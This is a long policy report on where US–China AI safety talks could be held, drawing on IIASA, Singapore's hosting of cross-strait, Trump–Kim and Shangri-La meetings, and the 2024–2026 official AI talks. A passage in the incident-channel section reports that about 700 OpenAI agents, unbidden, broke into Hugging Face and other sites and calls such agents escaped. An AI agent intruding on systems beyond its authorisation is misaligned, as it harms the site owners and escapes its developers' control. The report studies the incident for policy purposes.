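Western members wanted the director, Raiffa, to choose the researchers, while the Soviets wanted each country to have a strong say over its own. After about six months of debate, they agreed that Raiffa would choose from a list of names submitted by the Soviets, who would add more if he wanted nobody on it. By the end of his term in 1975, he was no longer restricted to lists. He gave all researchers fixed-term contracts, partly because every permanent job for a Westerner would have required one for an Easterner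 whose ability he could not judge.

Other controls were clumsier. Raiffa's Soviet deputy had to countersign every cheque Raiffa signed, but he was often in Moscow when Raiffa was in Massachusetts. Bundy got Raiffa a $300,000 discretionary fund from the Ford Foundation, and Raiffa spent the money first and asked the council to replenish it afterwards. Some members wanted to approve publications in advance but settled for a printed notice that the views were the author's own.

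The founders agreed very early to avoid military and strategic subjects. The first projects dealt with energy, ecology, water and mathematical methods. They focused on long-range problems because governments seemed less likely to interfere in those. The institute did no confidential research, so it also had no secrets that could be stolen.

Even civilian subjects could be too political. The Americans wanted a project on population, but Gvishiani said it would cause him trouble at home, where officials regarded overpopulation as a capitalist problem. Three years later the Soviets complained that the programme had nothing on population, so Raiffa and Gvishiani worked it into a project on food and agriculture. In 1974 Raiffa proposed inviting people interested in the Law of the Sea negotiations to spend a summer at Laxenburg to model the economics of seabed mining. The council rejected this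 as too close to politics.

### An example: acid rain

In the 1980s the institute built a computer model of acid rain in Europe called RAINS. Sulphur from power stations in one country often falls as acid on the forests and lakes of another, so each government has an incentive to leave emission cuts to its neighbours. The model estimates where the wind will carry each country's emissions and compares the acid that falls on each area with what the soil and water there can absorb. It also includes the cost of reducing emissions in each country and searches for the cheapest set of cuts that would protect a given area.

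McDonald reports that the UN's economic commission for Europe used the RAINS model from 1986 as the key scientific support for its negotiations on air pollution. A 1985 agreement had set the same 30 per cent cut in sulphur for every country. Its successor in 1994 set a different limit for each country, and negotiators drew on the model to work out those limits. By then the institute's council was no longer reluctant, as it had been at first, to get involved in live negotiations. Acid rain was also an easier subject than nuclear testing, because a government could share figures on its power stations without revealing anything about its weapons.

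### The funding crisis

Both superpowers worried about spies from the start. Raiffa assumed that some of his staff had links to intelligence services and tolerated this, which dismayed American officials. He kept no confidential files and never locked his office. McDonald thinks that the suspected Soviet and East European agents were mostly there to watch their own nationals.

In 1981 a British magazine accused Arkady Belozerov, the Soviet official in charge of the institute's external relations, of spying on North Sea oil exploration. He denied it, but resigned at once and went home. The Reagan administration, by then in office, preferred to isolate the Soviet Union. The National Science Foundation, the government agency that paid the American dues, had its international budget halved and chose to cut IIASA's funding entirely. It said other programmes mattered more, the Soviets gave too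 little in return, and the research was poor. Congress restored the money for 1982, but the administration removed it again from the next budget, this time also citing national security.

Part of the security concern was technology. In 1970 the Soviets had hinted that they might join only if the United States exempted the institute from its embargo on selling them computers, though they dropped the idea when the Americans ignored it. Now the institute had Western computers and international data connections in a building where Soviet staff worked. During the 1980s it reconfigured those connections and, in response to Washington's concerns, introduced new procedures. Two computer security experts from Bell Laboratories inspected the site in 1989.

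People still disagree about how strong the case against the institute was. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed classified documents in 1982 and concluded that it should stay in the institute. Reagan's science adviser replied in March that support would end completely, citing "Soviet abuse of the Institute" and the recent imposition of martial law in Poland. McDonald found some people who said the classified record fully justified the decision and others who called it an embarrassment to American intelligence.

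The National Academy gave notice that it would withdraw, but because the institute was non-governmental, another American body could take its place. Raiffa approached the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a private society in Massachusetts, which took over the membership on 1 January 1983. It raised $1.15 million from foundations and companies that year, which covered 57 per cent of the dues. The other members accepted the shortfall.

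The Soviets nearly left too, since many in Moscow saw no reason to pay if Washington didn't. Senior officials had already decided to withdraw when Gvishiani persuaded his new superior to oppose the decision, and the superior won over Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB. The Royal Society did leave, and British membership lapsed.

From 1984 the US government would consider funding individual projects, but each security review took more than a year. In 1989 the American Academy told the government it would give up the membership unless full support returned. That November, the month the Berlin Wall fell, officials from several agencies agreed that no security objection remained, and in December President George Bush decided to rejoin. The government still declined to pay ordinary dues, but it agreed to fund research.

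### Permanence and secrecy

A permanent institute gives people time to form unplanned collaborations. James Vaupel, an American demographer, and Anatoli Yashin, a Soviet mathematician, came to Laxenburg for different projects, met there in 1981 and wrote at least 13 papers together. A seven-week conference could have introduced them but not given them years to work together. Singapore's recurring scientific meeting on AI safety can bring people back together, but only for a few days at a time.

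An institute can also outlast a bad period in relations. Governments can let a conference lapse by not agreeing on the next date, but leaving IIASA required a decision, and the time this took allowed its supporters to organise. But a permanent body needs money every year, which gives its opponents a regular opportunity to cut its funding.

McDonald judges the institute's bridge-building a success because Eastern and Western researchers did good work together for so long, but he sees little evidence that their better understanding of each other systematically reached policy-makers. Solly Zuckerman, the British scientist who chaired much of the planning, wrote in 1988 that there was "little to boast about" on East–West understanding.

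IIASA's founders made it last by excluding the subjects on which the two sides most feared each other. Soviet and American researchers could work alongside each other there for years because none of their work was secret. The SALT talks could cover missiles because the delegations were small, official and under instructions, and went home between rounds.

An American–Chinese AI safety institute would find that bargain harder to strike. Its staff could compare published ways of testing models and publish better ones, much as IIASA did with acid rain. But detailed results on how a model can break into computer networks would help attackers as well as people trying to make the model safe. If the institute adopted IIASA's rule against confidential work, it would probably have to leave such results, and any unreleased models, to smaller official talks.

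## Singapore as host of political and defence meetings, 1993–2026

Tommy Koh, a former Singaporean ambassador to Washington, has argued that his country can help bring the United States and China together. Iau reports in the South China Morning Post that Koh cited Singapore's record as a go-between, including the 2018 talks between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. Singapore had earlier hosted two meetings between China and Taiwan, and American and Chinese defence chiefs can meet at a conference held there every year. Singapore's role in these meetings is easy to overrate, because the parties had usually settled the important questions before they arrived.

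### The Wang–Koo talks, 1993

China and Taiwan had been under separate governments since 1949, and neither government recognised the other. In 1991 each side set up a body that could negotiate without implying recognition. *The Koo-Wang Talks and the Prospect of Building Constructive and Stable Relations* (Chiu, 1993) describes the two organisations as private but authorised by their governments. Koo Chen-fu, a businessman, chaired Taiwan's, and Wang Daohan, a former mayor of Shanghai, chaired the mainland's. The planners of the institute at Laxenburg had used much the same arrangement so that East Germany could take part.

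In 1992 the mainland body invited Koo to visit. The talks were held in Singapore because of Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, who knew the leaders on both sides. According to Ying (2020) in the Chinese magazine Xinmin Weekly, Lee brokered the choice of venue while China's president, Yang Shangkun, was visiting Singapore. Analysts told the Taipei Times (2000) that the talks would have been impossible without Lee's consent and mediation. "Good offices" is probably a better term than "mediation", since none of these accounts describes Lee drafting any of the agreements.

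The physical arrangements were modest. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *China's Xi and Taiwan's Ma balance delicate diplomacy in Singapore talks* recounts that Koo and Wang took separate lifts to the meeting room, timed to arrive together so that neither had to wait for the other. They signed their agreements in the auditorium of a shipping company's office building. The ceremony lasted 20 minutes, according to a photograph caption in the National Archives of Singapore's *Chairman of China's Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits* (1993).

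Before the meeting, the two sides had held several rounds of preparatory talks and agreed to treat it as non-governmental and practical, which left sovereignty off the agenda. Over three days they concluded four agreements: one on checking notarised documents, one on lost registered mail, one setting up regular contact between the two bodies, and a general joint accord. Mail and documents mattered to families with relatives or property on the other side, and officials could regulate both without deciding which government was legitimate. The Independent, reporting from Singapore, called the talks the highest-level contact since the civil war.

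About twenty further consultations followed, with setbacks. China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan around the island's 1996 presidential election. Wang and Koo met again in Shanghai in 1998. In 1999, after Taiwan's president described relations with China as being between states, Beijing broke off the talks, and the two bodies did not meet again until 2008.

Lee's own usefulness faded sooner. RSIS's *Singapore Venue of Choice* (2015) describes how he publicly appealed for calm in 1996, and a Chinese vice-premier, Qian Qichen, replied that the matter was internal and did not involve outsiders. By 2000, many critics in Taiwan thought he was too inflexible and too obviously biased towards one side to be much use as a go-between. A host that stays silent about the dispute avoids this problem, though Lee's willingness to talk about it may be why both sides had listened to him.

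### The Ma–Xi meeting, 2015

When cross-strait talks resumed in 2008, the two sides met in each other's cities and did not need Singapore again until their leaders wanted to meet. Du writes in *A trusted friend to both Beijing and Taipei* that Lee had expected such direct talks to make his country's role irrelevant.

Ma Ying-jeou, Taiwan's president, had hoped to meet Xi Jinping at a summit of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum. Beijing keeps Taiwan's presidents away from those summits because their presence would suggest that Taiwan is a state. In October 2015 the mainland's top official for Taiwan affairs raised the idea of a leaders' meeting. His Taiwanese counterpart proposed the coming APEC summit in Manila, was turned down, and then suggested Singapore, where Xi was about to make a state visit.

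Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *MFA Spokesman's Comments in response to media queries on the announcement* (2015) that both sides had asked it to help and to provide the venue. It also restated its "One China" policy and described the meeting as separate from Xi's state visit. Both points made the venue easier to accept, because Beijing was very unlikely to meet Taiwan's president in a country that treated him as a foreign head of state, and Ma needed the meeting not to look like an addition to Xi's visit.

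Du doesn't think impartiality explains the choice, because practically every country in East Asia follows a one-China policy and could claim the same. He gives more weight to the Singaporean leaders' friendship with both sides and their knowledge of the dispute. He also notes that Singapore chose to host the 1993 talks but was chosen as host in 2015. Li Mingjiang, a scholar in Singapore, offered the simpler explanation that there were few places where the two leaders could meet.

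The protocol was more elaborate when Xi Jinping and Ma Ying-jeou met in 2015 than it had been in 1993. Each man had several titles that the other could not use, so they would call each other "Mister" (Ramzy, 2015). They entered the room from different sides. At dinner they sat next to each other at a round table, so they did not have to choose who would take the host's seat (Reuters, 2015). They split the bill. Yin and Lee (2015) reported that the two sides would also share the cost of the room at the Shangri-La Hotel, and quoted a Taiwanese official as saying that the dinner was not about "who will be whose guest".

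The two governments worked out most of this between themselves. Singapore's job was to carry it out and to deal with whatever they had missed. The hotel took down the national flags at its entrance. According to the Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, the Singaporean government issued new press passes that used the Western calendar. (Taiwan's official calendar counts from the founding of the Republic of China in 1912, so 2015 was the year 104.)

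Singapore could also keep protesters away. New Bloom (2015), a Taiwanese magazine critical of the meeting, counted this among Singapore's attractions as a venue, since supporters of independence for Taiwan or Tibet could not legally demonstrate there. The Liberty Times relayed a reporter's claim on Facebook that police, at the request of Chinese officials, had removed a Taiwanese woman from the hotel for waving her flag while Chinese onlookers waved theirs. The evidence is thin, but if the claim is true, the host's policing was not even-handed, which makes a neutral venue less valuable to the side whose flag is removed.

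The meeting between Xi and Ma produced no document, and *The Xi-Ma Meeting* (Copper, 2015) notes that nobody had expected one. Xi agreed to a hotline between the two offices that handle cross-strait affairs. Ma told reporters that such meetings should become frequent (The Edge Malaysia, *Leaders of China and Taiwan hold historic first meeting*), and Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) said afterwards that this one had set a precedent.

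Two months after Ma Ying-jeou and Xi Jinping met in Singapore in November 2015, Taiwan's voters elected Tsai Ing-wen, who had warned that the meeting might be only a "news moment". Careful protocol had let the two leaders meet without conceding anything about each other's status, but it gave the next government in Taipei no reason to accept Beijing's terms. Tsai would not endorse Beijing's formula for relations, and Beijing suspended official contact in 2016. Ma next met Xi in Beijing in 2024, when he no longer held office.

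### The Trump–Kim summit, 2018

In March 2018 Trump accepted an invitation to meet Kim, North Korea's leader. The United States and North Korea had no diplomatic relations, and neither man could easily go to the other's capital. Possible sites included Mongolia, Geneva and Sweden. For a while Trump publicly favoured Panmunjom, the truce village on the inter-Korean border where Kim had just met South Korea's president. On 10 May Trump announced that Singapore would host the summit.

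Singapore had practical advantages. The United States and North Korea both had embassies there, which gave their advance teams a base and secure communications. The government could control who entered the country and had long experience of protecting visiting leaders. Singapore is also a much shorter flight from Pyongyang than Switzerland is, and many observers doubted that Kim's old Soviet-built aircraft could manage a longer trip. Kim borrowed a Boeing 747 from Air China, so distance may have mattered less than they supposed.

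Singapore was closer to the United States than to North Korea. American forces used its bases, and in November 2017 it had stopped trading with North Korea to comply with international sanctions. Kim accepted Singapore as the venue anyway, presumably because it had kept up diplomatic relations with North Korea and he trusted it to protect him.

The summit took place on 12 June at the Capella Hotel on Sentosa, a resort island. Singapore spent about S$16.3 million (US$12 million), less than the S$20 million its prime minister had forecast. Security was the largest expense. The government deployed more than 5,000 police and other officers, restricted the airspace, and set up a media centre for about 2,500 journalists. It also paid Kim's hotel bill. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, visited Washington and Pyongyang in the week before the summit to discuss the arrangements.

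Singapore was still exposed to the parties' changes of mind. Trump cancelled the summit on 24 May and revived it on 1 June, leaving Singapore less than two weeks to finish preparing for a meeting that might not happen.

American and North Korean negotiators worked on the text at Panmunjom and then in a Singapore hotel until the day before the summit. The statement Trump and Kim signed was little more than a page long. In it, they promised to build new relations between their countries, to work for a lasting peace in Korea, and to recover the remains of soldiers missing from the Korean War. Kim also committed North Korea to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the statement did not define the phrase, set a deadline or mention inspections. It also left out Trump's largest concession, a halt to military exercises with South Korea, which he announced at his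 press conference.

North Korea handed over 55 boxes of remains in July, but the nuclear talks made no further progress. When Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi in February 2019, they ended the talks early and cancelled a scheduled signing ceremony. Trump said Kim had wanted all sanctions lifted in return for closing the Yongbyon nuclear complex. North Korea's foreign minister said the North had asked for only some to be lifted. American officials also complained that the North Koreans they had dealt with before the summit had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons.

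Vietnam also had good relations with the United States and North Korea, hosted both embassies and ran a secure summit. Yet the two leaders, who had signed a statement in Singapore less than nine months earlier, left Hanoi without signing anything. The outcomes differed because in Singapore they could sign a list of aims, while in Hanoi they had to agree on which nuclear facilities North Korea would dismantle in exchange for relief from which sanctions. Specialists might have prepared those terms between the summits if Kim had let them.

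### The Shangri-La Dialogue

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a British think tank, has held a defence conference at the Shangri-La Hotel almost every year since 2002. Officials and experts from about 45 countries attend, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Pentagon chief says US seeks 'stable equilibrium' with China in Asia* (2026). Ministers give speeches in the ballroom and meet privately between sessions.

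This suits American and Chinese defence chiefs because both have another reason to be in Singapore. The date is also fixed well in advance, which may help when relations are poor, since nobody has to propose a meeting from scratch.

It works only if China sends somebody senior enough. A Chinese defence minister first came in 2011, and for the next several conferences Beijing sent lower-ranking delegations. From 2019 to 2024 its minister attended every time, with these results:

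| Year | Senior Chinese delegate | Meeting with the US defence secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Wei Fenghe, minister | Yes |
| 2020–21 | No conference, because of the pandemic | None |
| 2022 | Wei Fenghe, minister | Yes |
| 2023 | Li Shangfu, minister | Beijing declined; a handshake at dinner |
| 2024 | Dong Jun, minister | Yes |
| 2025 | Hu Gangfeng, vice-president of a military university | No minister present |
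| 2026 | Meng Xiangqing, professor at the same university | No minister present |

The 2022 meeting shows that such contact may do little in a crisis. Two months later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and Beijing cut off several military channels. In 2023 the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons remained in force and were an obstacle. The two sides did better in 2024, when Lloyd Austin and Dong agreed to maintain military dialogue, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Pentagon chief says ready to 'fight and win' against China*.

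Dong then stayed away in 2025. Pete Hegseth, the new US defence secretary, told the conference, "We are here this morning. Somebody else isn't." A fixed annual event makes an absence conspicuous, and Hegseth used Dong's to criticise China.

By May 2026 relations had improved, and Trump had just met Xi in Beijing. In 2025 Hegseth had said that the threat from China could be imminent. CBS News' *Hegseth tones down warnings about China* reports that he now told journalists the United States respected China's ambitions. But Dong, his Chinese counterpart, was absent again, and Hegseth said he wished Dong had come. KIOS's *Hegseth urges Asian leaders to boost military spending against China* (2026) describes the Chinese delegation as lower-level military experts and scholars. Beijing's attendance in Singapore isn't a reliable guide to the state of the relationship, because no minister came in 2026,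 when relations were fairly good, whereas one had come in 2023, when they were poor, although he refused to talk.

Analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News think China has become confident enough to see little point in answering critics in public. *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026), a hostile account in the Hong Kong Herald, suggests that the successors to Wei and Li may not want, or be allowed, to attend because both men have since received suspended death sentences.

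Reuters reported in June 2023 that the Singaporean government had for several years gathered senior officials from about two dozen intelligence agencies, including American and Chinese ones, at a separate venue on the same weekend as the Shangri-La Dialogue. This is a more encouraging precedent for talks about sensitive technology than the Dialogue's public speeches, because the meetings had stayed out of the news until then.

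### Hegseth on AI guardrails

Hegseth also spoke about AI during the 2026 conference, though there is no public record of him discussing it there with anyone from China. At the US embassy in Singapore on 30 May, he told the Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, that the US and China had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails on AI together, and that such conversations were "productive between two strong countries". He added that it was also his department's job "to run the fastest" (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*).

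The two governments had reached this understanding earlier that month in Beijing, where Hegseth had accompanied Trump. Singapore was only where a reporter asked him about it. By his account, the two governments agreed only to keep discussing whether to cooperate, which commits them to little. China's defence minister had not come to Singapore, so Hegseth could not follow up with him there.

### What carries over to expert talks

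None of these meetings was a technical dialogue, which would not need much of what Singapore did well in them. A meeting of thirty engineers doesn't require 5,000 police officers or a media centre. The United States and China recognise each other, so their specialists can arrive together. A milder version of the status problem remains, because a researcher at a Chinese state laboratory may be free to attend as an individual but not as the laboratory's representative. Listing participants by name alone would help in roughly the same way as Ma and Xi's use of "Mister", which let them avoid official titles.

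The annual conference is the easiest part to copy. If specialists from both countries already come to Singapore for a scientific meeting, as some do for its conferences on AI safety, a few can stay an extra day and talk privately. Beijing's decisions about the rank of its delegates would also matter less, because a delegation of professors, which disappointed Hegseth, would suit Track II talks well.

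Lee Kuan Yew's contribution is much harder to reproduce, because he had known the leaders involved for decades. The nearest equivalent in a technical dialogue would be a scientist whom both delegations trusted to chair a session and summarise it fairly. The political meetings Singapore has hosted do not show whether it has such scientists or how well it would protect visitors' data.

The 1993 talks are probably a better model for AI specialists than the grander 2018 summit. Wang and Koo had permission to settle a few narrow matters, such as registered mail, and did so while the main dispute went on. American and Chinese specialists with similar permission might start with something similarly routine, such as a common format for reporting how a model was tested.

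## Official US–China AI talks: Geneva in 2024, then the two countries' own cities in 2026

In May 2024 mid-level US and Chinese officials met for a day in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. They complained about each other afterwards and never held a second round. In 2026 the two governments discussed AI again in Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen, and agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The talks in the two countries' own cities produced more than the talks in neutral Geneva, but the venue may not explain the difference, because the officials, the relationship and the technology had also changed.

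### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official at the National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

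*Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, says both governments had low expectations for the talks and thought it a good sign that they were meeting at all while relations were so tense.

Each side published its own readout. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive, and said the two delegations had compared their approaches to AI safety and the US had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. In their readout, the Chinese favoured the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI and, in words quoted by RSIS, "expressed a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure", referring to export controls on advanced AI technology.

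Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. This contrast fits the leaders of the delegations better than their full membership, since Yang's team included people from technical ministries. But Yang was a diplomat responsible for relations with America, and he probably saw the export controls as the most important AI issue between the two countries.

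Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, is harsher. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the 2024 talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and says each side arrived with its own expectations about the agenda and the likely results. Hass had left government years earlier, so his verdict is second-hand, but it agrees with Singer's account and the two readouts.

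The two governments had agreed on the place and date of the meeting but not its purpose. The scientists who came to Geneva in 1958 had also arrived with conflicting expectations, but they had seven weeks to get past them, while the AI delegations had one day. A host acting as an intermediary could have discovered the mismatch beforehand by carrying a draft agenda between the governments, but so could either country's embassy.

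At the time, RSIS counted the Geneva meeting as a success simply for setting a precedent for more talks, but it also warned that an administration under Donald Trump might suspend them altogether. Biden's officials did not hold another round in their remaining eight months, although Switzerland was available as a host throughout.

### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima during the annual APEC summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was the most specific thing the two countries had said together about AI. However, it is a single sentence, with no definition of human control and no method for either side to check that the other was complying.

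The Geneva meeting may deserve less credit for this agreement than it gets in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022, and an American official publicly urged China to match it in early May 2024, before the meeting. Experts in unofficial dialogues had also been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years. Geneva gave the Americans another chance to raise the idea, but the leaders could have adopted it without that meeting.

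Lima was also in a third country, but the two presidents met there because both were attending APEC, not because it was neutral ground. Defence ministers likewise meet in Singapore because they are attending the Shangri-La Dialogue.

### The trade rounds of 2025

Third countries were much more useful for trade. In the spring of 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 per cent. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, then met five times in six months, in five countries:

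| Dates in 2025 | City | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May | Geneva | Each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days |
| 9–10 June | London | A framework for carrying out the Geneva terms, including Chinese exports of rare earths |
| 28–29 July | Stockholm | Groundwork for extending the truce by another 90 days |
| 14–15 September | Madrid | A framework for moving TikTok's American business out of Chinese control |
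| 25–26 October | Kuala Lumpur | The outline of a wider deal for the two presidents |

Trump and Xi settled that deal in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to lift controls on rare earths and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) records that eleven months later the two presidents endorsed an extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes.

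With tariffs that high, neither government can have wanted to be seen asking for relief in the other's capital, which explains why the negotiators met in third countries. Ministers' travel plans probably explain much of why the host country kept changing. The Madrid round came just before Trump's state visit to Britain, for which Bessent was travelling to Europe anyway, and Trump was attending a summit of South-East Asian leaders in Kuala Lumpur on the weekend of the talks there. Changing hosts also kept any one of them from becoming indispensable. China negotiated in Britain, Sweden and Spain, all of which are NATO members.

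The first trade round also took place in Geneva, almost exactly a year after the AI talks, and produced a truce in two days. The trade negotiators had three advantages that the AI delegations lacked: they were senior enough to change tariffs, both sides wanted lower tariffs, and they could measure concessions in percentage points.

Bessent and He met in a third country again in March 2026, this time in Paris, to prepare for Trump's visit to China. By September they were meeting in New York. The leaders had by then set up a Board of Trade to manage tariffs on less sensitive goods. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the board first met on 13 November, by video. Third-country rounds therefore continued after the worst of the trade war, but became less necessary once the two sides had a standing arrangement and were visiting each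 other again.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump planned to visit Beijing in the first week of April 2026 but postponed the trip because of the war with Iran, according to the encyclopedia entry *2026 state visit by Donald Trump to China*. He arrived on 13 May. After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish a dialogue between the two governments.

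The announcement did not give the talks' subject, participants or date. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements, said their aim would be to keep powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, and thought the talks could begin in four to eight weeks. China did not confirm his timetable.

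The same newsletter collects the views of Chinese scholars, who mostly wanted narrow talks. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI systems for safety, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, was open to the two sides exchanging methods of testing models, but warned that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had drawn up alone.

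Singer had proposed much the same starting point on the eve of the summit, and he is more specific than most about where a technical exchange should stop. He thinks the two sides could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. But he says they should not explain the prompts they use to make a model reveal sensitive data, or share the specialist biological knowledge they feed into their models. He wants the American government to work closely with AI companies, which know the systems best and would notice if a conversation was about to reveal a trade secret. He also rejects any deal in which the United States eases its chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises.

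Chinese and American experts agreed fairly closely on what to discuss, but the governments had not published an agenda. In July Hass said that both sides needed to align their agendas and expectations before their officials met, or they would repeat the 2024 Geneva talks. He thought the most promising subject was the use of AI in cyberattacks, especially on critical infrastructure such as power grids.

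### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent's eight weeks ran out in mid-July, but he did not announce that the dialogue had been established until 20 September, eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit. He had just met He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. He said the next meeting might follow in two months and that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026) add in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that he did not explain how this would work.

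Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussion within "consultations on economic and trade issues" and describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. This put AI on the agenda of a negotiation that both governments already cared about, with a senior official on each side. But both officials were economic policy-makers who also had tariffs, soybeans and chips to discuss in the same sitting. In 2024 the Chinese delegation's interest in export controls had crowded out discussion of safety, and a trade negotiation seems poorly suited to keeping the two subjects apart.

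The timing was also awkward, because on 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. China called the accusation groundless. The talks went ahead anyway, which suggests both governments wanted them.

Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit three days after the New York talks. Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that humans must keep control of the technology. Trump had written beforehand that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to Hindustan Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*.

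Both governments then published lists of what they had agreed, and the AI items nearly match. China's list includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which includes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with the same purpose, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents".

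The difference in names comes from Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake and wants American documents to call it super intelligence. (Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, which isn't what he means.) The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and kept writing "AI" in its own documents. This handled the disagreement well, since neither side had to change its text, but it could cause trouble if the two governments later have to write a joint definition of an incident.

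CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) concluded that the summit produced no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the working groups that came out of it. The summit was a clear improvement on the 2024 Geneva talks because this time the two sides gave similar accounts of what they had discussed, and both named a month for the next exchange.

### How an incident channel would work

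In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI had not told them to attack it, and later acknowledged that its agents had also got into other sites, including an Australian government data portal. If something similar hit a Chinese power company, Beijing might well take it for an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes researcher Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately.

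With a channel, the government of the country the agents came from would have someone to call. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, told Lim and Kok that it would need named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He sees it as an advantage that two governments can use the channel without trusting each other, as long as they admit that both are vulnerable.

The two governments had not published any of these details by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Specialists would have to define the term. If the threshold were too low, the channel would be overloaded with reports of routine hacking, but if it were too high, an official might not call until the other side had already drawn its own conclusions.

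Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who also wrote the RSIS commentary on the 2024 talks, thinks the two governments could easily set up the channel but doubts that they would use it effectively. He also points out that it does not include companies, although an AI developer would probably be the first to know that its agents had escaped.

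### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York about the next summit, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the meeting was to advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This was the closest either government had come to describing a technical dialogue. VOA, the American state broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

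Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting APEC. They talked for about an hour, then had an unplanned lunch. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the dialogue, the channel or the testing of models. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that, according to Beijing, Trump welcomed cooperation on "super intelligence".

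The United States had not published an account of the meeting by the next day, according to NDTV. The American version comes from remarks to journalists. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. In May his defence secretary had described only an agreement to keep discussing whether to have guardrails.

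Bessent said on television that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Such a commitment would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese sentence about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but far vaguer. Until Beijing confirms the commitment, it is safer to treat it as one official's description of a conversation.

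In September the two governments had published matching lists, but in November one published a general sentence and the other made larger claims without publishing a text. Specialists need written instructions. Without them, an engineer at a meeting on "joint guardrails" would not know whether the term meant tests before release, limits on military systems or something else.

### The position in early December

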